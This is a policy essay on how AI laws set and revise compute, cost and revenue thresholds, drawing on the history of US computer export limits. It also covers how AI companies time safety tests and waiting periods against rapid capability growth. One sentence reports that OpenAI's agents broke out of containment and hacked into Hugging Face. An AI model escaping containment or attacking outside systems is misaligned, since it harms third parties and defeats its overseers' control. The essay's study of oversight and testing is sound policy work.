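A law can base its threshold on the dollar cost of training compute. California's SB 1047, a predecessor of SB 53, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if the computing also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That month he also requested the study that Bommasani and colleagues delivered in 2025.

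A limit on training cost adjusts to chip prices automatically. At Clark's 2024 price of $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that compute gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year, so the same money would buy about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP three years later. The amount of compute needed to reach the limit therefore rises, but much more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs, so the number of covered models would keep growing.

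Models with a given capability fall below a fixed dollar limit sooner than a fixed FLOP limit, because falling compute prices add to the effect of efficiency gains. If compute gets 1.35 times cheaper and training becomes three times more efficient each year, the cost of reaching the same capability falls about fourfold a year. A model that cost $100 million to train could be matched for about $25 million a year later and $6 million the year after that.

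The cost of a run is also harder to establish than its compute. At $2 per chip-hour a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $69 million, and at $3 it costs $104 million, so the choice of price alone can determine whether a model falls under a $100 million limit. SB 1047 dealt with part of this problem by referring to average cloud prices, since a company that owns its chips has no rental bill. Erben and colleagues add that it is unclear whether the cost should include staff and earlier experiments. They consider cost thresholds workable but see little advantage over compute thresholds.

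Money is more useful for separating large companies from small ones. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Accountants already check revenue, and nobody needs to inspect a training run to measure it. This approach assumes that the companies with the most dangerous models also have high sales, but a laboratory funded by investors can train at the frontier for years without a product. The law also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales take off in January can remain on the lighter duties until the following January.

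SB 53's revenue test doesn't solve the problem with its compute threshold, because a company must meet both conditions. A developer with billions in revenue that never trains a model above 10^26 FLOP isn't a frontier developer under the law. Requiring only one of the two would be no better, since the law would then cover every bank and supermarket chain with enough revenue. A law that dropped the compute condition would need some other evidence that the company develops advanced AI.

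### Regulating the developer instead of the model

A law could cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI development each year, whatever the size of its individual models. Research spending could be evidence of what a company can do, and the case for using it grows stronger as individual training runs become a poorer guide.

A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI compute can buy about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, at Clark's figures. Kumar and Manning assume that about 40% of the industry's AI compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and the rest to serving users, experiments and other work. If the company follows this pattern, it has about 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP for training, enough for six models of 9 × 10^25 FLOP each. None would cross a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but a spending threshold would cover the company from the start. The 40% figure is uncertain, with published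 estimates for 2024 as high as 90%, but a higher share would only leave room for more models below the compute threshold.

A rule for developers would also avoid many of the counting problems described earlier. Regulators could tell who is covered without deciding whether a distilled or further-trained model is a new one. Erben and colleagues say that frequent updates make that decision steadily harder, and that companies' secrecy about technical details makes any approach focused on models more difficult. Spending is a total for the whole company, so it includes the failed experiments and abandoned models that the European Commission leaves out of its count.

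Many risks also arise in the company as a whole. A developer needs security to prevent theft of any of its models, and its staff need protection if they report a danger. Some of the worst incidents can happen before a model is released. When OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked into Hugging Face, the important factor was how the company tested and contained its systems. A threshold that applies to one model at a time is a clumsy way to regulate those practices.

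One objection to a spending threshold is that companies have more freedom in what they label AI research than in how many operations they run. A developer can also receive computing power from an investor instead of buying it, or place some of its work in a separate company. Lawmakers can require affiliates to combine their figures, as SB 53 does for revenue, and can value donated computing at market prices, but regulators would then have to examine corporate structures as well as models. A dollar limit also needs updating, because investment in AI has grown so quickly that a sum only a few leaders spend today could soon be ordinary.

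A company's spending also doesn't show which of its models need testing. A large developer may release dozens of models a year, most of them small and harmless, and fully evaluating each one would waste the company's and the regulator's time. The law would still need a second rule to choose which models to test. That rule could be a compute threshold or a requirement to test any model more capable than those the company has already tested. Because the company would already be covered, a mistake in the second rule would be less serious than it is under SB 53, where a model below the threshold can escape the duty to report altogether.

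The hardest objection is about small developers. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, a company could match one of today's 10^26 FLOP models for $1.9 million in December 2028. That company would be far below a $1 billion spending limit or a $500 million revenue limit, and lowering either limit enough to include it would also include thousands of ordinary businesses.

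## Who can change a threshold, and how long does it take?

A formula can keep a threshold working for longer, but eventually somebody has to change the number or the formula. From the early 1990s until 2006, for example, the United States used one measure of computing performance to decide which computers companies could export without a licence, and it raised the limit seven times.

### A limit that rose a thousandfold

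The unit was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It measured how fast a machine could run, whereas today's thresholds measure how much computation went into a model. The US government worried that fast computers would help other countries simulate nuclear tests and design weapons. In 1992, the Commerce Department required a licence to export any computer above 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a paper for the US Congress.

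From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by risk. The table's limits from 1996 onward are for tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
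| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Over the ten years the limit rose 974-fold, an average of one doubling a year. But it stayed the same for three and a half years after January 1996, then rose 27-fold for civilian buyers by January 2002. By 2004 ordinary new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so a company would have needed a licence to export any of them under the 1992 limit.

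Congress became uneasy about the increases and added a second control in November 1997. Anyone selling a machine above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department first, and the sale needed a licence if the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days. The President could raise this notification level only by sending Congress a report and then waiting 180 days. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000. The report had to cover whether other countries already sold comparable machines, the machines' military uses, and how those uses would affect national security.

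The licence limit could rise at once but the notification level had to wait, so the two controls were at different levels for a time. The licence limit rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, but the notification level did not reach 28,000 until 28 February 2001, according to the Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002). By then the President had already announced a rise to 85,000 under the shorter wait, and that notification level took effect on 20 March, 20 days after the previous one.

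### What the auditors found

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, repeatedly found that the government had not justified its increases to the threshold. For the 1996 increase, officials relied on a Stanford University study which concluded that the spread of computers up to 7,000 MTOPS would be impossible to control by 1997. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study had no empirical evidence for this. The study had also failed to assess, as it was supposed to, what the countries of concern could do with such computers. Licences issued fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

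GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) pointed out that buyers could get around the limit by linking many small machines, each below it, into a cluster. It reported that people had built clusters from ordinary parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. Raising the limit could not fix this flaw, because the rule applied to individual machines but the government was worried about what the whole installation could do.

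The last increase, to 190,000 MTOPS, began with a letter from an industry group. Manufacturers said that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and the President's report to Congress named ten companies that would make them. GAO's auditors then contacted all ten and found only one, Unisys, producing such a server (*Export Controls*, 2002). The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply, and senior officials said they lacked the resources to do so. The new limit freed machines that met 98% of the US Defense Department's own computing needs.

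The Commerce Department rejected these findings and said that it had reviewed the controls thoroughly with other agencies. The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps but argued that clustering had made the controls ineffective anyway. That argument is partly persuasive, although a Defense Department analysis in October 2001 had concluded that clusters could not match a purpose-built supercomputer. Either way, the government had accepted an incorrect forecast from the companies that would benefit from it.

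### Replacing the unit

Replacing the unit took much longer than raising the limit. The Stanford study called MTOPS a poor measure in 1995, but the government raised the limit six more times before replacing MTOPS. In 2002 the Commerce Department told the auditors that dropping MTOPS would require a new law.

The replacement came through an international agreement. The Defense and Energy Departments assessed the options in 2004. In April 2005 the United States proposed a new measure to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, and the group agreed in December. The President reported to Congress in February 2006, and the rule took effect on 24 April, more than ten years after the Stanford study.

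The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the reasons for the change. The old formula counted low-precision operations, which cheap chips performed in large numbers, so it overstated a machine's scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. It also treated collections of ordinary chips as equal to specialised vector supercomputers, although the vector machines mattered more for national security. The new unit, the weighted teraflop, counts trillions of high-precision operations per second and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and a machine built from ordinary processors reached at 2.5 trillion.

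While rewriting the rules, the bureau also found an outdated clause that exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from an extra review of licence applications. The exemption made sense when the main limit in that part of the rules was 260. In 1998 that limit rose to 2,000, so no computer that needed a licence was slow enough for the exemption, but officials overlooked the clause in successive revisions. The European Commission's guidelines on AI avoid this problem for modified models by setting the fallback test at a third of the relevant threshold, so the test changes whenever the threshold does.

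The Wassenaar countries raised the limit again in December 2015, after the new unit was introduced, and the President reported the new limit to Congress the following June, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary*.

The most useful lesson for AI rules comes from the Commerce Department's aim, which was to keep the limit just above what buyers could get elsewhere, because a control on freely available goods achieves little. The limit therefore had to follow the market, and it rose whether or not the machines had become less dangerous. This reasoning, like the AI Diffusion rule's exemption based on open models, suits export controls better than testing and reporting rules. Officials who raise an AI threshold simply because more models have crossed it are applying export-control reasoning to a different problem.

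### The EU procedure

Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the European Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The wording allows the Commission to raise or lower the number.

The Commission changes a threshold through a delegated act, a measure that changes details of a law without the full legislative process. Under Article 97 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission first consults experts from the member states. It usually also publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. It then adopts the act and sends it to the European Parliament and to the Council, where the national governments sit. Each has three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The new threshold becomes law if neither objects in that time, or sooner if both say they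 have no objection.

Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block the act, and the Council needs a qualified majority, which is at least 55% of the member states with at least 65% of the population. Neither can rewrite the act, but either can revoke the power to adopt such acts. That power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

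If preparation takes two months, the whole procedure takes five to eight months. At 4.6× growth a year, the compute used in the largest training runs would roughly double in five months and nearly triple in eight. The Commission should therefore base the threshold on the conditions it expects when the act takes effect rather than those at the time of drafting.

Article 51(3) also lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators. It does not mention replacing compute as the measure, so dropping compute would probably require amending the Act. The EU can do that reasonably fast when governments want it. For example, changes that the Commission proposed in November 2025 took effect in July 2026.

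### Three years at 10^25

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission drew on a pool of 15 outside experts. One result was a study for the Joint Research Centre, in which Erben and colleagues advised the Commission in 2025 to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They argued that 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. They also proposed reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covered, how much recent models had gained in capability, and how far efficiency had improved.

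Elsewhere in the study, Erben and colleagues lean towards a standing body that continuously monitors the link between compute and capability. Such a body would build up expertise that an occasional committee lacks, and it could respond to a breakthrough between reviews, but developers would have less predictability. The study does not represent the Commission's position. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that such advice ages quickly, writing that they would probably have recommended something different a year earlier. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

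Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany were also pushing for a higher threshold, to relieve their own companies. Experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio supported a revision as well. The Commission planned to brief the member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

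Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April 2026, the European Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set it at 10^25. By then, more than two and a half years had passed since negotiators agreed on the number. At 4.6× a year, the largest training runs would have grown about fiftyfold in that time.

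The Commission never started the objection period, so that period can't explain the delay. The law sets no deadline for the Commission to decide whether a revision is necessary. By contrast, the July 2026 amendments, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, require the Commission to adopt, by 2 August 2027, separate delegated acts on how the high-risk rules apply to products that other EU laws already cover.

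Preparatory work continues. On 16 November 2026, the Commission's AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on developments in capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the Commission adopted a new threshold in December 2026, it would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

The Commission may have avoided a mistake by delaying. If it had followed the 2025 advice, the EU threshold would now be 10^26, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 would fall below it. The Commission could still have designated those models one by one, but Anthropic did not publish its compute figures until December 2026. The advice was sensible when Erben and colleagues gave it, because they believed that compute was growing faster than efficiency. Regular reviews would have given the Commission a chance to correct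 the number, but raising it once and then making no decision for another three years could have been worse than doing nothing.

### Revision in the United States

Biden's 2023 executive order had the most flexible arrangement. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters companies had to report, and to update the definition regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data, and clusters with a theoretical speed above 10^20 FLOP per second.

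The Secretary could change any of these without a vote in Congress. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports and kept the 10^26 threshold. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau finished the rule, so only the interim numbers ever applied. He could abolish the system in a day because Biden had set it up without Congress.

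California's SB 53 sets its threshold of 10^26 operations in the statute, so only the Legislature can change it. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" and send the Legislature its recommendations. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

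Suppose the department recommends a lower threshold on that date and the Legislature passes a bill during 2027. An ordinary California law takes effect the following January, so the new threshold would apply from the start of 2028. In the meantime, the compute needed to match one of today's 10^26 FLOP models would have fallen to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP if efficiency improves threefold a year, or to 1.7 × 10^25 if it improves sixfold. The Legislature can make a law take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

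SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency revise the bill's compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, with the approval of a new expert board. Its cost thresholds could change only with inflation. SB 53, its successor, kept the yearly review but removed the power to revise thresholds by regulation. This makes SB 53's thresholds more predictable for companies, but much slower to change after a disclosure like Anthropic's.

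New York's RAISE Act also sets its threshold in the statute. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish yearly reports. The office could tell lawmakers that the threshold is outdated, but changing it would normally take another statute. If both states changed their thresholds, they might choose different numbers, and companies would then have to follow two definitions of a frontier model instead of the one they have today.

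### The FRONTIER Act and the fear of a movable threshold

Representatives Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) and Jay Obernolte (R-California) introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would bring the approach of SB 53 and the RAISE Act into federal law by requiring published safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports. According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, it also includes a power to order emergency shutdowns and a licensing scheme for companies with very high revenue and AI spending. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would enforce it, and states would permanently lose the power to regulate the same matters. The bill has not become law, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless Congress passes it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

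The dispute over the bill began with its thresholds. An early analysis, which thezvi describes, accepted that the bill would not stop anyone from publishing open-weight models, but condemned it because the regulator could change the thresholds later. Developers lose control of open-weight models once they publish them. A small company that the law does not cover today might therefore be covered after a change that no legislator voted on, and have duties it could no longer carry out.

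Supporters of open models could raise the same objection to the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill introduced around the same time. It would require large providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers. The bill covers only models that a company hosts, since nobody can switch off a copy that someone has downloaded. If a later government widened the definition to include open models, their developers could not comply.

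thezvi, who had not yet read the whole FRONTIER Act when he replied to the objection, considers it a demand that no serious law could meet. A law cannot both guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever officials decide, and prevent catastrophes that such models might cause. Of the Kill Switch Act, he argues that a government that wanted to ban open models in practice already has other tools for it.

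This protects better against a hostile government than a careless one. Officials who lower a threshold to cover a capable closed model may unintentionally cover dozens of open ones too, as any reduction from 10^26 to 10^25 would. Lawmakers can prevent this by writing the intended coverage into the law. For example, they could apply a lower compute threshold only to companies above a certain revenue, as Anthropic has proposed in California. The regulator could then change the compute figure without covering small developers.

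A regulator can also misuse its power by being too lenient. thezvi points out that if the Under Secretary didn't want to enforce the FRONTIER Act, nobody else could, because the states would have given up their own powers. Raising a threshold until it covered almost nobody could have much the same effect. The historical evidence points more toward leniency. The government raised the MTOPS limit seven times and never lowered it, and the last increase began with a request from industry. France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to help their own firms. Anthropic's request for a lower threshold in California is unusual.

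### Speed against certainty

The arrangements differ in who can stop a change and how long a change must wait. The last column shows how much the largest training runs grow during that wait, at 4.6× a year.

| Rule | Who changes the number | Who can stop it | Usual minimum wait | Growth meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export notification level, from October 2000 | President | Congress, by passing a law | 60 days | 1.3× |
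| 2023 executive order | Secretary of Commerce | President | None fixed | None |
| EU AI Act | Commission | Parliament or Council | 3 months | 1.5× |
| California SB 53 | Legislature | Governor, by veto | About a year after the yearly advice | 4.6× |

A threshold that can be changed quickly still won't change unless someone decides to act. The EU could have revised its threshold several times since 2024, and the US Commerce Department had more than a year to replace the interim figures. The MTOPS limit changed more often because computer makers lost sales whenever it fell behind the hardware, and they pressed the government to raise it. An AI threshold that is too low creates similar pressure to raise it, but there is less pressure to lower one that is too high, because the harm falls mostly on the public, which rarely notices.

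A deadline would help. If a law required the regulator to publish a decision with reasons every six months, even if it decided to change nothing, a missed revision would at least be visible, and courts and legislators would have something to examine. But the export rules show that requiring reasons may not be enough. Congress required a written justification for every increase, and auditors repeatedly found the justifications inadequate. The increases took effect anyway, because Congress could stop them only by passing a law, which the President could veto. The EU has a stronger check, because Parliament or the Council can block a change with a single vote.

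Companies need some notice, since a threshold may change while a model is in training. The EU's objection period of three to six months is about as long as one training run, so part of the apparent delay also gives developers legal certainty. Erben and colleagues suggest a minimum period between changes, which would protect developers from constant adjustment, combined with an emergency procedure for unexpected breakthroughs. That procedure would depend heavily on trust in the officials who declare the emergency.

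An increase in a threshold can take effect quickly once officials have checked the evidence, because companies freed from a duty need no time to prepare. A reduction creates new duties, so a law could apply it only to training runs that begin after a set date. That would avoid surprises but exempt models already in training, which could be the most capable ones in a year of rapid progress.

The Commission can act on a single model faster than it can move the threshold. It can designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk without a delegated act, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The decision affects only one provider, which can challenge it in court, so this power is also harder to misuse on a large scale. Designation still depends on officials learning that the model exists and what it can do, and a developer below the threshold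 has no duty to notify them. SB 53 gives California's officials no power to designate individual models.

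## How often should a model be tested again as it is scaled up?

An official who designates a model for scrutiny still has to find out what it can do. A test shows only what the model could do at the time, so the result goes out of date as developers change the model, but they can't run every test continuously. According to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, benchmarks run fairly quickly, but studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous need human experts and take longer. Developers therefore test at intervals and have to allow for capabilities the model might gain between tests.

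### A margin for the time between tests

Suppose a model passes a safety test today, and its developer will test it again once effective compute has grown fourfold. If the model acquires a dangerous capability at twice today's effective compute, and effective compute grows exponentially at a steady rate, the model will have that capability for half the time between the two tests.

The usual remedy is to set the alarm below the capability threshold. The safety margin, or buffer, is how much further effective compute would have to grow to take a model from the alarm to the threshold. It has to cover the growth until the next test, and also the growth while the company runs that test and puts safeguards in place:

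safety margin ≥ growth between tests × growth during testing and response

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for testing at every fourfold increase in effective compute and set a sixfold margin. In the worst case, a model falls just short of triggering the alarm at one test and has four times the effective compute at the next, which leaves 6 / 4 = 1.5× for everything else. If training compute grows 4.5× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 13.5× a year and uses up that 1.5× in 1.9 months. If they grow 5× and 6×, effective compute grows 30× a year and uses it up in 1.4 months.

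Safeguards can easily take longer than that to build. Under a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level if it could not put its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards in place immediately.

### The multiples of 2023 and 2024

Three companies published testing intervals as multiples of effective compute. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic chose 4×, and Google DeepMind chose 6× in May 2024. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 12 × ln M / ln g months to grow by a factor of M.

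| Company | Multiple | Time at 13.5× a year | Time at 30× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2× | 3.2 months | 2.4 months |
| Anthropic | 4× | 6.4 months | 4.9 months |
| Google DeepMind | 6× | 8.3 months | 6.3 months |

Faster growth shortens every interval by about a quarter. A company that staffed its testing for the slower rate would have to run four rounds in the time planned for three.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a limit of three months, mainly to cover fine-tuning, which can make a model much more capable with little compute. A compute trigger was not enough because, by Heim's estimate, fine-tuning, better prompting and similar techniques can be worth 5 to 20 times the training compute. Most of that range is above all three multiples, so a developer could make a whole testing interval's worth of progress without starting a new pretraining run.

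At the growth rates in the table, the three-month limit would normally have come before the fourfold trigger, because effective compute grows only 1.9× in three months at the slower rate and 2.3× at the faster one. The fourfold trigger mattered for sudden jumps, such as a new model much larger than the last.

A training run might last four months at a steady speed and end with 16 times the effective compute of the last model tested. Under a doubling rule, the developer would test after about two weeks, one month and two months, and again at the end. Under a fourfold rule, it would test after one month and at the end. Under a sixfold rule, the only test during training would come after six weeks.

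The Frontier Model Forum cautions that a benchmark might be uninformative on an early-stage model that has not yet been fine-tuned. A half-trained model may hold knowledge that it can't yet use to answer a question properly. The Forum suggests measuring how well the model predicts scientific or technical text during training, which gives a continuous signal before ordinary benchmarks become informative. It also describes developers running part of a benchmark first, and the full benchmark only if the results come close to an area of concern.

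### What went wrong with the margin

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month limit. It had spent the extra days getting the best performance out of the model, which it thought improved the results. It extended the limit to six months so that its teams would not have to rush.

Anthropic admitted a more serious problem in the same review. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its techniques did not let it predict with confidence how far a model was from a threshold. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It had also left basic techniques out of some tests, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A test without these techniques gives a warning later than it should,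 so the true margin is smaller than planned.

Lengthening the interval between tests used up more of the margin. A sixfold margin lasts 8.3 months at the slower growth rate and 6.3 months at the faster one. Tests every three months would have left the company at least three months to respond at either rate. Tests every six months would leave it 2.3 months at the slower rate and about ten days at the faster one.

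Efficiency is hard to measure, and getting it wrong does similar damage. Suppose a developer's compute grows 4.5× a year, and it believes its efficiency improves threefold a year when the real figure is sixfold. After 6.4 months, it calculates that effective compute has grown fourfold and schedules a test. Effective compute has actually grown 5.8×, so the sixfold margin is almost gone before the test begins.

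Anthropic judged the risk minimal in 2024 because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) says that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and lists this as a limitation of its case on misaligned models. If that happens, a margin set as a multiple of compute gives little protection, because a model could go from well below the alarm to above the threshold in one step.

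### What replaced the multiples

The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 assessment still listed Anthropic's trigger of a fourfold increase in effective compute, alongside the six-month limit. Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite of the policy in February. The July update, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), sets timing by the calendar and the company's own judgement, with no multiple of effective compute.

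Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of what it has released since the last one. Each report covers all publicly deployed models, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already reported on. Between reports, the company must produce a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it determines to be significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has publicly analysed. It must also do so when it determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, in which case it has 30 days to publish.

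The 30 days run from the determination, so an internal model can be in use before the analysis appears. The next Risk Report must also assess whether decisions to use such models internally between reports still seem reasonable. This review is useful for learning from mistakes, but it happens too late to prevent them.

A Risk Report may describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. If the next report comes six months later, the information in the latest one can be seven months old by then. Over seven months, time horizons double at METR's older rate and grow almost fourfold at its newer one. The separate analyses are meant to fill that gap, but they depend on Anthropic deciding that a model is "significantly" better. A series of small improvements, none significant alone, could add up to a large one without prompting an analysis.

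Anthropic rewrote its policy mainly because of competition. The earlier version promised to keep its models' risks acceptable whatever other companies did, but Anthropic now argues that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones could set the pace. It also writes that AI is developing too fast for it to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. This is at least consistent with dropping a fixed multiple, since a developer that doesn't know how far its model is from a threshold has no good way to choose between 4× and 6×.

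OpenAI dropped its doubling rule in April 2025. Its revised framework tied testing to planned releases and relied more on automated tests, which staff can repeat often enough to keep up with frequent updates. The change suits models that improve between large training runs, but it also makes the release date the most important point for testing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), the framework also let OpenAI relax its own safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

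Google DeepMind removed its sixfold figure in February 2025 but kept the idea behind it. It said it would test its most powerful models regularly, with an alert level set to go off if a model might reach a dangerous capability before the next round of tests. If progress made that margin too small, the company could test more often or change the alert level. This is probably the most sensible form of the rule, since it adjusts when growth speeds up. But outsiders can't tell what growth rate the company has assumed, or when that assumption is wrong.

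That loss is smaller than it looks for the compute multiples, because outsiders never knew a company's effective compute and so could not check a fourfold rule. But anyone with the dates of two evaluations could check the three-month limit. That was the limit Anthropic reported missing, and it said by exactly how many days.

### The EU's timing rules

The three companies that dropped their published multiples still have to decide how often to retest their models, because all of them have signed the EU's Code of Practice. The Code requires lighter tests throughout a model's life. A signatory can tie these tests to elapsed time, training compute, stages of development, or changes in who can use the model, which tools it has, or how much compute it may spend on an answer. The tests can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's standard for full evaluations.

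The Code doesn't name a multiple. A company could tell the Commission that it tests at every fourfold step, or choose a much looser interval, and the AI Office would have to judge whether the justification is sound. The office could ask what growth rate the company assumed. If the interval implies growth of 13.5× a year but the company's own plans imply 30×, the office would have good reason to ask for a shorter interval.

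A signatory must complete a full risk assessment and a Model Report for the AI Office before it places a model on the EU market. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Further training, new tools or a serious incident could each do this. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment and the update before offering the changed model on the market.

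A signatory must also send an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months, unless, for example, a model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

Six months is a long time at the growth rates above, but this limit is less risky than a six-month interval in a company policy because it applies to one model already on the market, and a more capable successor normally needs its own report before release. The weakness is a model that a company keeps for its own research, which may go through only the lighter tests, at points the company picked. Such a model may be the company's strongest and may be helping to build the next one.

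### Waiting before a model builds its successor

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a law covering that gap. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the law would require developers to assess risks each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally. It would also impose a waiting period after training, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

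The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, which then do the same. The wait, like a testing interval, raises the question of how far capabilities can advance in a fixed number of days.

| Wait | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.05× | 1.09× |
| 60 days | 1.2× | 1.5× |
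| 90 days | 1.3× | 1.8× |

METR reported a horizon of 27 hours in November. After 90 days of growth, that would be about 36 hours at the slower rate and 48 at the faster. If researchers had to wait 90 days, the newest model's horizon would therefore be up to 1.8 times that of the model they were using. The same wait holds researchers back more when progress is fast. Evaluators would also have to examine a bigger jump in the same 90 days, so a wait that is long enough for testing at the slower rate may be too short at the faster one.

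Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which Amodei calls an experiment and may lengthen. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The 14 days apply only to capabilities research, so staff can use a new model for safety and security work immediately.

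Two weeks is too short for much outside scrutiny. Anthropic asks external reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days. Reviewers who took that long could finish within a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, even on the generous assumption that no progress happens during them. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt a wait of 60 to 90 days unless its competitors do the same.

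*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives a more detailed and even smaller estimate, adding the wait to a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. Research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

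Suppose, for illustration, that the older model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it 2.5 times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of unassisted work instead of 150. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 30 days' worth in 12 days, so the wait sets it back by 12 days.

The delay per generation would be larger if each new model were a much bigger improvement on the last, which is when slowing down is most needed. But frequent releases make such large improvements less likely. techtrenches.dev, a blog by a software developer, dates Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5 to 22 September and of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to 9 November, 48 days later. If a company finishes training models at that pace and each is only slightly better, it may also argue that none of them is "significantly" more capable and that the wait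 doesn't apply. The proposal needs a way to measure what counts as "significantly", and it would be safer to compare each model with the last one that went through a full wait than with its immediate predecessor.

techtrenches.dev raises a different objection, which is that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the company is waiting. Outsiders never saw the original November date for pretraining and won't see the day it starts. The company also draws the line between capabilities research, which must wait, and safety research, which needn't. The blog does accept that Anthropic probably moved the date, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. No comparable document backs the 14 days.

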